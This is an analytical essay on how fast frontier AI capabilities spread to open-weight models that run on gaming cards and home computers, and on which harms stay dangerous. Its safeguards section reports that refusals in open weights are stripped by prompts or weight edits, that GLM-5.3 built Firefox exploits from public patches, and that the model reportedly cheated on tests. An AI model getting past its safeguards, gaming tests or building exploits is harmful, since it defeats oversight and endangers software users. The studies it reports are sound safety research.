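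The price of a sufficiently powerful graphics card has risen. Lee and colleagues put it at $1,599 or more in 2023 and about $3,399 in 2026. Epoch AI gave a price of just under $2,500 for an RTX 5090 in August 2025. A small criminal group or a keen hobbyist can afford this, but most households don't own a comparable card.

If an expensive desktop with 512 GB of memory counts as a personal device, as in the last row of the table, the best open-weight model of June 2026 could run on one as soon as Z.ai published it. Anyone who can afford the machine would then avoid the second delay in the critics' argument. Owners of a gaming card would still have to wait until someone built an equally good model small enough to run on it.

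### How far behind a gaming card is

The August 2025 study by Epoch AI is the main attempt to measure the full delay between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in a model that fits on a gaming card. Epoch AI collected the best open-weight models that would fit on Nvidia's top gaming card at the time. For each of four measures, it drew one trend line through these models' scores over time and another through the scores of the best models of any kind, then calculated the average distance between the lines in months.

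| Measure | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in many subjects) | 7.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users vote between two models' answers) | 12.4 |

The four measurements are not fully independent, because the Artificial Analysis index included scores from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. LM Arena's users bring their own questions, so developers can't train on them in advance, which may be why the lag was longest there. Epoch AI warned that, because developers train on benchmark questions, the real-world lag may be somewhat longer than measured. The LM Arena lag was shrinking, though, because the small models' ratings were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier.

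How far a small model trails the frontier depends on the measure. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, released on 29 July 2025, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 on its release on 5 December 2024, so the small model was about eight months behind. But it hadn't caught up with o1 on any of the other three measures. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 71% to o1's 75%. The most recent record it had beaten on that test was o1-mini's 62%, set in September 2024, which put it more than ten months behind. By the time of its release, the frontier had also advanced on the index, where xAI's Grok 4 scored 68.

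Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws the policy conclusion that any capability that appears at the frontier will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. It also says that billions of people have access to models that run on a personal computer. The evidence doesn't support claims this broad. The study mostly tested short answers to questions, one of its four lags was longer than a year, and it assumed a $2,500 graphics card that billions of people do not own.

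### Small models in 2026

Epoch AI had not updated the study by late November 2026. The closest substitute, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026), reports that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the firm's index, matching GPT-5 on its "medium" setting, and that Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5 on "low". OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, so Gemma 4 took eight months to match the "low" setting. Both settings limit how long GPT-5 reasons before answering, so the lag behind GPT-5 at its best was longer.

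The small models had also caught up unevenly. On AA-Omniscience, a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 on both settings. Qwen3.5's largest version, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30. Artificial Analysis attributes the small models' lower scores to size, because a model with fewer parameters has less room to store facts, and says that longer reasoning doesn't make up for this. A small model is likely to be weakest at tasks that depend on obscure knowledge, unless the user gives it documents or a search engine to consult.

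Four months later the small models had gained another ten points. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, notes that this score put Alibaba's new model one point behind both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed frontier on this index in mid-June. Qwen3.8 27B came close to the same level two months later, so it lagged the frontier by five to six months.

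That figure is probably too low. GLM-5.2 itself was six months behind on CAISI's broader tests, and tuning to benchmarks inflates small models' scores the most. Based on the 2026 evidence, a lag of eight months to a year seems more accurate for models that run on a gaming card, though nobody has measured it with private tests.

The model size needed for a given score kept falling through the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks small open models on a newer composite score, the Progress Index. In November 2026 the leaders were Nanbeige4.3-33B with 306 and Qwen3.8 27B with 303. Muse Glimmer had 267. K2 Horizon 7B, which needs only about 3.5 GB at 4 bits and so fits in an ordinary laptop, scored 263. That put it ahead of Gemma 4 31B, which scored 254 and had been among the best models for a gaming card in April.

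Claims about phones are harder to verify. The investor Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that Gemma 4 E4B, the larger of Google's two phone models, matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model of May 2024. He based this on public benchmarks, including old ones such as HumanEval and GSM8K that developers have had years to train for. His claim might hold for everyday questions. The measurements on the iPhone 16 Pro are less favorable, but they are of weaker models from 2025.

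Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how much of what people want from AI a local model can handle. They used about a million single questions, half of them prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT and most of the rest reasoning problems. The best local model handled 23% of them successfully in 2023 and 71% in 2025.

That 71% is the score of gpt-oss-120b, which the team ran on a 128 GB machine, so it isn't direct evidence of what a gaming card can do. The dense Qwen3-32B, which fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, succeeded on 69.5% of the questions. That is within the margin of error of the larger model's score, although compressing Qwen3-32B to 4 bits might lower its score by a few points. The paper doesn't classify Qwen3-32B as local because it limits local models to 20 billion parameters used per token, however many they store. gpt-oss-120b is within that limit.

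The paper's headline figure, 88.7%, is less useful. It is the share of questions that at least one of more than 20 local models got right, and a user would not know which model to ask. Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses at multiple-choice questions. On the chat prompts, a model succeeded if it did at least as well as Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that was not at the frontier.

### Long tasks

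A model that answers questions well may still be poor at working alone for hours, and many of the harms that worry governments, such as breaking into a company's network, take that kind of work. A model doing this work runs as an AI agent, which means it runs in a loop, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, and reads the results before choosing the next step. Because each step depends on earlier results, an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

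Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small experiment with AI agents on a Mac with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory, and on a data-centre machine with eight H100 chips. On 80 command-line tasks, the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded 37.5% of the time on the Mac, where they had quantised it to fit, and 39.7% in the data centre. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be chance. The Mac took eleven times as long. Qwen3-30B was the only model in the experiment small enough for a gaming card. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, it solved 6.4% on the Mac and 8.6% in the data centre, so the model limited its score more than the hardware did.

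Small models have improved at this since. Google reports that Gemma 4 31B scores 76.9% on τ²-bench, a test of using tools to handle customers' requests, up from 16.2% for Gemma 3 27B a year earlier. But the older model had to answer without reasoning first, and the test was becoming easy for newer models. On a newer and harder version set in a bank, *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports scores of only 15.1% for Gemma 4 31B, 16.7% for Qwen3.6-27B and 23.5% for Muse Glimmer itself.

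In the same paper, Qwen3.6-27B completed 60.7% of tasks on a revised version of the command-line test, roughly double the share gpt-oss-120b completed in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the test differ and the measurements are Meta's own. Still, Meta published several results in which its rival won, including this one. Independent tests by Artificial Analysis gave a similar result. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on the company's index of agent tasks in April 2026, nine points above GPT-5 on "medium". Small models have caught up faster on these fairly short tasks than in factual knowledge.

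Osman, a practitioner, says that in mid-2025 no local model worked properly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's program for software agents. The first that did, GLM-4.5 Air, needed at least four gaming cards, but a year later a single card could run a better model.

Small models still have particular weaknesses as agents. For example, they often get the format of a tool request wrong, so the tool doesn't run. *Mingbird* (2026) calls this fault salient in small-model runs. Software can force the model to produce valid requests, but studies that the paper cites find that strict formats have drawbacks. How well a small model performs therefore depends partly on the program around it, and a skilled user will get more out of it than a benchmark score suggests.

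Long tasks are also slow on a personal device. Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens in the tests behind its index score of 42. At about 40 tokens a second, the M4 Max's ceiling for a model of this size, one Mac answering one question at a time would need four weeks to generate that many. Someone with a single target may accept the wait, and can shorten it by adding machines or using a faster model.

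This evidence doesn't show what a model running on a gaming card can do on the longest tasks. Even GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the attack on AISI's simulated company network. A model with a twenty-eighth of its parameters could well stall earlier, even though it nearly matches GLM-5.2's index score.

### Whether scarce memory will slow this down

Memory chips were in short supply in 2026, as AI data centres and makers of consumer devices competed for them. If personal devices stop gaining memory, it might seem that the models they can run would stop improving.

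Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the memory of the best consumer hardware for AI grew about 126-fold between 2012 and 2025, doubling roughly every 22 months. Much of the recent growth came from the switch to shared memory in machines like Apple's. Memory on gaming cards grew far less, from 24 GB on the RTX 4090 to 32 GB on the RTX 5090, and in October 2026 Meta still treated 32 GB as the practical ceiling for consumer hardware. Lee and colleagues report higher card prices, and Osman notes that the RTX 3090, released in 2020, now sells for more than it did new. Both observations are consistent with a shortage, but demand for the cards themselves would also raise prices, and it is normal for Nvidia to go a year without releasing a gaming card with more memory.

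A memory shortage would mostly affect who can afford the large desktops. It would do little to slow progress in the models that run on a gaming card, because recent gains there have not come from extra memory. Gemma 3 scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis index in March 2025, and Gemma 4 31B scored 39 thirteen months later while needing only slightly more memory. Qwen's score rose from 42 to 52 between April and August 2026 with no change in model size.

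In mid-2026 Osman predicted that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he called this conservative. By August, Qwen3.8 27B scored one point below GLM-5.2 on at least one index, and anyone with a three-year-old RTX 4090 could download and run it.

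## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

A model that runs on one gaming card still takes far more hardware to train. Premise 3 also includes the claim that the training compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, which matters most if today's developers stop publishing their weights. Researchers agree that it falls, but their estimates for language models range from a factor of about 2 to 60 a year. At the fastest rate, a capability that takes a large data centre to train today would need only a single gaming card about two years from now. At the slowest rate, reaching that point would take more than a decade.

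### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of what cheaper training does. A developer spends i dollars on compute and gets b operations for the money, so b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for the price performance of the hardware. Those operations produce an AI model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency. Together,

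p = f_a(f_h(i))

From 2006 to 2021, the number of operations per dollar from graphics processors used for machine learning doubled about every two years. Researchers also kept finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford to do it. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys a better model each year. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company at the frontier, a smaller firm and an individual, each with a constant budget. The company is first to train a model with some new capability. Later the smaller firm can do it, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the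 company has a much better model.

The length of the delay depends on how far apart the budgets are:

years of delay = log(ratio of the budgets) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3 times a year and hardware about 1.3 times, which together cut the cost of a given capability to roughly a quarter each year. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million to train. At that rate, a firm with $1 million could match it after 3.3 years, and a person with $10,000 could match it after 6.6 years. By then, $100 million would buy a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the start.

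Frontier developers also increase their budgets over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms, and estimates combined growth of about tenfold a year, which it calls conservative. Individuals get the better hardware and perhaps the better algorithms, but not the higher spending, so they fall further behind the frontier even as they gain capabilities it reached earlier. Large companies also keep some of their algorithms secret, and several design their own chips.

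Tasks with a performance ceiling are the exception. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times a student's budget can hardly do better than the student. Some harmful tasks may have a similar ceiling. Once a model can reliably explain how to do something dangerous, a larger model adds little, and the leader loses its advantage on that task.

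The basic model also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues drop this assumption later in the paper, because publishing a model's weights immediately gives everyone that model's capabilities, whatever their budget. The access effect spreads capabilities more slowly, but it would continue even if nobody published another model.

### What the estimates measure

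The oldest careful estimate is for image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that training a model to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019. The requirement had halved every 16 months. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware would have improved about 11-fold over the same period.

The compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance is usually estimated to fall by a factor of about 3 each year. This estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports the paper's result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 each year,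 with a range of about 2 to 6. At a factor of 3 each year, a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,100 in 2024.

This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason before it answers, which have given developers many of their gains since 2023.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the fall by benchmark results instead, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

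C = k log F + b

Here k is how much extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing small and large models that one developer trained in the same way, because any difference in capability between them must come from compute. Calculating b for other models then showed it rising by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

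The weak point is k, because the researchers had suitable data for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year based on Llama 2 and by a factor of 20 based on Llama 3.1. When extra compute seems to add little capability, as it does for Llama 3.1, the formula attributes most of the progress to algorithms. Given the uncertainty across all three families, the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out.

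The 6-times figure is based on the models with the highest capability at each date. When Ho and colleagues instead use the models with the best algorithms, which are often cheaper, their central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

The highest estimates are for catch-up, the rate at which followers reduce the training compute needed to match what a leader has already done. Researchers measure it by picking a benchmark score, listing each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that did, and fitting a line through those models. For models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis index, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 16 a year at the median score level and nearly 60 as a weighted average. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) therefore gives the range of published estimates as 3 to 60.

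| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers as accurate as AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Skill at predicting text, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Results on many benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | Results on many benchmarks | 9 times (3 to 40) |
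| Catch-up | Cheapest model at each index score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Followers should progress faster than the frontier, because they can copy published methods and distil stronger models. Ho and colleagues' main estimate leaves out models they know to be distilled. That makes sense for measuring progress in algorithms, but a regulator worried about newcomers would want to include distilled models, because newcomers will use any help they can get.

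The compute needed for a given capability can fall quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. If that pace continued, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 each year.

But the catch-up figures are unreliable. At individual score levels, they range from 2 times a year to almost 30,000. Outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most models, and this method uses the lowest estimate at each level, so a single estimate that is far too low can set the trend. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less compute, by the available estimates. A week is too short for better algorithms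 to explain the difference. Tuning to benchmarks, which inflates newer models' scores, also distorts the figures.

### Moving the cost from training to use

A different objection to the high estimates is that reasoning models get some of their capability from compute at the time of use. Comparing training compute alone leaves this out, which makes the saving look larger than it is. In the Qwen example, the newer model achieved its score in reasoning mode. It cost more to run than the older, larger model because its price per token was about the same and it wrote many more tokens, so part of the cost had moved from the developer to the user.

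Some of the saving was still real, because even before it was trained to reason, the newer Qwen model was about as good as the older one on a tenth of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that, for the industry as a whole, the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

Whether this shift matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants one dangerous answer can leave a model reasoning on a home computer all night, but the extra computation limits how many long jobs a user can run at once.

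The compute needed to catch up to a given capability, including gains from distillation and reasoning, seems more likely to fall by around 10 times a year than by 60. A rate of 10 is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best algorithms and somewhat below the catch-up median, which has several upward biases. It is also close to the rate the catch-up method gives for the original GPT-4. The compute needed to match that model fell by between 8 and 9 times a year from March 2023 to July 2025.

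### Whether small developers share in the gains

Ho and colleagues assumed in their estimates that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it was false for the most important algorithmic improvement of the past decade.

They began with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They reverted one improvement at a time to its older version and measured how much more compute the network needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested together cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers mostly used before 2017. This is far less than the factor of 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings.

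They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from needing 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target to needing 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model of 2023, and estimated that the transformer would need 352 times less compute at that scale.

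The other improvement that depends on scale came from correcting how developers divide compute between network size and training text. In 2020 researchers recommended putting most of it into size, but in 2022 others showed that the two should grow together. At 2023 levels of compute, this reduced the amount needed by another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total gain since 2012 comes to 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, compared with the 22,000 times found in the 2024 study. A developer with only 10^16 operations may have gained as little as 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law alone gives in a decade.

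If this is right, the access effect is weaker than the headline rates suggest, because people with small budgets get less out of each advance. The historical rate may also not continue, because part of it came from switching from LSTMs to transformers. GPT-4 is already a transformer, so that switch can't reduce the compute needed to match it. Without the switch, the gains that the paper accounts for between 2017 and 2023 come to only about tenfold, or roughly 1.5 times a year. Progress could continue at 3 times a year only if researchers found another improvement as large, or if the gains came from sources the paper didn't test.

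The finding also supports the case for hardware-based control. If many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, chip controls would also slow the algorithmic progress that is expected to defeat them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers might not recognise a valuable idea without enough compute to try it at scale.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a model that runs on a gaming card, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. The researchers did not test better training data or mixture-of-experts designs. The study also stops in 2023, before nearly all the developments that make catch-up look fast, including reasoning and heavy training on other models' outputs.

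A model that is small enough to run at home can still take a lot of compute to train, so the rapid improvement of small models does not by itself refute the paper. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A dense model with 27 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The companies that make the best small models are large compute users, so their success is little evidence that anyone could train such models at home, though it is good evidence that people can run them there.

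### The price of running a model

The price of inference fell by 5 to 10 times a year for models with the same benchmark score, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the prices that companies charged for models between April 2024 and late 2025, and the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks. It multiplies the two to get the price of running a whole benchmark, which is a fairer measure than the price per token because reasoning models use many more tokens.

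Studies of the price per token alone find much faster falls. Tadepalli cites falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

Only part of the fall in price comes from better algorithms. Chips also became cheaper, and companies cut their profit margins as competition grew. To limit the effect of margins, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Any company may offer such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3 times a year. On GPQA Diamond it was 3.2 times, though Tadepalli gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

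People who run models on their own computers get this threefold improvement by downloading a newer model. They benefit from cheaper hardware only when they buy a new card, and they don't benefit from the price war between AI companies. So the headline rate of 5 to 10 times overstates how fast their machines' capacity grows.

Prices also fell at very different rates, by a factor of 31 a year at the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7 at the lowest. One possible reason is that developers apply distillation and sparse designs mainly to their more capable models. Another is that most of the saving comes soon after somebody first reaches a capability level, while there is still a lot of waste to remove. In that case, extrapolating from a capability's first year would overestimate how fast its price falls later.

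In October 2026 Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency gains. He gave half the weight to this inference figure and divided the rest between two estimates for language-model training and one for image recognition. The result was about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. His lowest input, 1.1 times a year, counts only the gains that don't depend on scale. He describes the data as noisy and says existing estimates disagree more about efficiency than about any other input. He made the pooled estimate for a question about automated AI research, where inference matters more than training, and it leaves out the catch-up figures. Still, it shows that a careful reader of the literature in late 2026 could settle on a number below 3.

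### Training on one gaming card

According to Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours stopping the development of more advanced AI, controlling compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The time until then can be estimated roughly.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 can do at most about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the mode normally used for training. If it achieves 40% of that, which is optimistic, and runs without a break for a year, it completes about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. A capability that takes 10^25 operations today, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, needs about 3,800 times as many. To estimate how many years it will take for that capability to need only one year on this card, divide the logarithm of 3,800 by the logarithm of the factor by which the required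 compute falls each year.

| Yearly fall in training compute | Years until one card is enough | Years until ten cards are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| 3 times | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 6 times | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The table assumes that the cards don't improve. If they get 1.3 times faster each year while the compute needed falls threefold each year, one card will be enough in about 6 years instead of 7.5.

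GPT-4 provides a rough check on the fastest rate. It came out in March 2023, after a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations. If the compute needed to match it had fallen 60-fold a year, someone with one RTX 5090 could have started training its equal by the middle of 2025, but nobody seems to have done so. At the slower rate in the catch-up data for GPT-4's level of capability, the date would be the spring of 2027, and even that looks too early.

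People can run such a model at home years before they can train one there. According to Sokhansanj, people could already run a model as capable as GPT-4 on a personal computer by mid-2025. Developers can also widen this gap on purpose. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a developer can cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute to train it. The models best suited to personal devices are therefore ones that companies with data centres have trained for unusually long. As long as these companies publish the weights, hardly anyone has a reason to train a general-purpose model on a gaming card.

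The extrapolation could fail in several ways, most of which would make the wait longer. Training takes several times as much memory per parameter as running a model, so one card can't hold a large model while training it. A year on one card is also only enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 110 billion tokens, whereas developers now train models of that size on trillions. Better algorithms can extract more from each token, but a model can't learn facts it has never read, so any capability that depends on broad knowledge probably requires a minimum amount of training. Trend lines fitted to past models won't show where that minimum is. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, better algorithms would also help less at smaller compute budgets.

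Secrecy also slows the fall for followers. The 3-times estimate comes largely from years when companies published their methods, and Pilz and colleagues observed as early as 2023 that the leading developers were publishing much less. Followers would then have to rely more on distillation.

However, AI systems may speed up algorithmic progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that this progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early. A new type of network that is as big an advance as the transformer was in 2017 could also greatly reduce the compute needed within a year or two. Because of these possibilities, Barnett proposes that governments restrict research into more efficient training as well as chips. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers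 forget a method.

Control over training would weaken well before a single card was enough. A small company can afford a hundred H100 chips and fit them in one room. Running for a year at 30% of their maximum speed, they complete about 9 × 10^23 operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, one that takes 10^25 operations today would be within that total in a little over two years. If it falls by a factor of 6, this would happen in about sixteen months.

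## Whether capability that is months old is still dangerous

By the time an ability appears in a model that anyone can download, the best closed models are more capable. Premise 4 of the critics' argument is that the ability is still dangerous. That is true of some harms but doubtful for others, because defenders with better models can block only some attacks.

### Absolute and relative danger

A danger is *absolute* if a model above a certain level of capability enables the harm regardless of what models other people have. For example, a recipe for poison works just as well when the police employ a brilliant chemist. A danger is *relative* if the harm depends on the attacker's model being better than the defender's, just as a forged banknote works only if the forger's printer is better than the shop's detector.

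A relative danger depends on the protection that defenders have already put in place. A strong model in a company's data centre doesn't protect a hospital until someone has used it to find the flaws in the hospital's software and fixed them. Suppose attackers get each new capability six months after it first appears. If defenders need four months to turn that capability into working protection, the protection is always ready before attackers get the capability. If defenders need twelve months, attackers have six months to use each new capability before the protection is ready.

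Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, makes a related distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government with a "frontier target" wants to track or limit the very best models, so it can concentrate on a few enormous projects. A government with a "fixed-capability target", such as stopping people from engineering smallpox in a garage, has to restrict one level of ability even as that level gets cheaper to reach every year. Toner puts both biological weapons and attacks on power grids in the second group. Some object that defences built with a GPT-6 could stop hackers who have only a GPT-5, and Toner thinks this is true to some extent in some cases.

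### Safeguards on published weights

Published models can't be relied on to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but its report added that users who host the model themselves can circumvent any such safeguards.

A more recent study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), examined the successor that Z.ai released in August 2026. The researchers work at Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models and so benefits when open ones look dangerous. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. The researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals. The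 altered version could still do most of its normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

Attackers may not need to go to that trouble. In a test by the security company Irregular, the official version of GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A regulator should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do, regardless of what its developer has trained it to refuse.

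### Help with a pathogen

Biology is the clearest candidate for absolute danger. If a model can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, a better model elsewhere does not make the pathogen less infectious. Pilz and colleagues expect stronger models to help defenders in many fields, but they single out biotechnology as a field that may greatly favour attackers.

It is less clear that models are capable enough to be dangerous. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that its models were, according to several of its own biology tests, "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Such tests mostly measure what a model knows, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong, and a novice may not know which questions to ask.

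*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group had access to the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference which chance could easily explain. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

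The trial used models that were at the frontier in mid-2025. If models that run on a gaming card are eight months to a year behind the frontier, they reached roughly that level in the first half of 2026. They would probably help a novice less than the trial's models did, because small models are weakest on obscure facts. The trial is therefore mildly reassuring about what people can run at home now.

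The trial is much less reassuring about later models. So few people finished the sequence that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the plausible range of effects includes more than a doubling. It also tested only novices, and a trained biologist might get more from the same advice. No comparable trial of 2026's models seems to have appeared, and on current trends gaming cards will run models of that level during 2027. If those models do help, the danger will be absolute, meaning that it will remain even though laboratories will have better models by then.

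### Flaws in software

Hacking is more plausibly a relative danger, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and a defender who finds one first can remove it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, started early. Its *The zero-days are numbered* describes how its engineers found 22 security bugs with Claude Opus 4.6 and then 271 more with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which they fixed in a single release in April 2026. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports Mozilla's total of 423 security fixes for that month, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months.

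Mozilla's engineers think this changes an old imbalance between attackers and defenders. A browser has so much code that its makers never expected to find every flaw, while an attacker needed only one and could spend months of expert labour looking for it. If a model can cheaply find everything that an expert could, those months no longer give the attacker an advantage. The engineers had so far met no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly.

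In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested that condition by giving GLM-5.3 the task of exploiting Firefox's patch gap (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The patch gap is the time between when Mozilla publishes the source code of a fix and when it ships the new version of Firefox. During that time, anyone can read the code and try to work out what the flaw was. Exploiting the gap used to take a skilled person a lot of time.

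For each of six Firefox versions, the model received the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, adds that Mozilla labels security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to recognise which changes mattered. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone. Its goal was to build a web page that would copy a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page.

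GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. They told the model the work was a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would. None of the companies that hosted the model for them intervened.

The figure of six out of six overstates how general the result is. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on another, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release after the researchers reported it, so future attempts should be harder. The team also spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Google's Chrome, and it failed. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have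 to pay for some of that too. Ament and her co-authors make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Still, the experiment weakens the simple version of the relative view. Mozilla's engineers had been searching Firefox with leading closed models since February, and in the autumn a freely available model exploited a flaw that they had either missed or introduced since. The flaws that a stronger model finds can even help attackers for a while, because each fix that Mozilla publishes shows where a flaw is, and attackers can exploit it until users install the update. During this patch gap, defenders need faster updates more than a better model.

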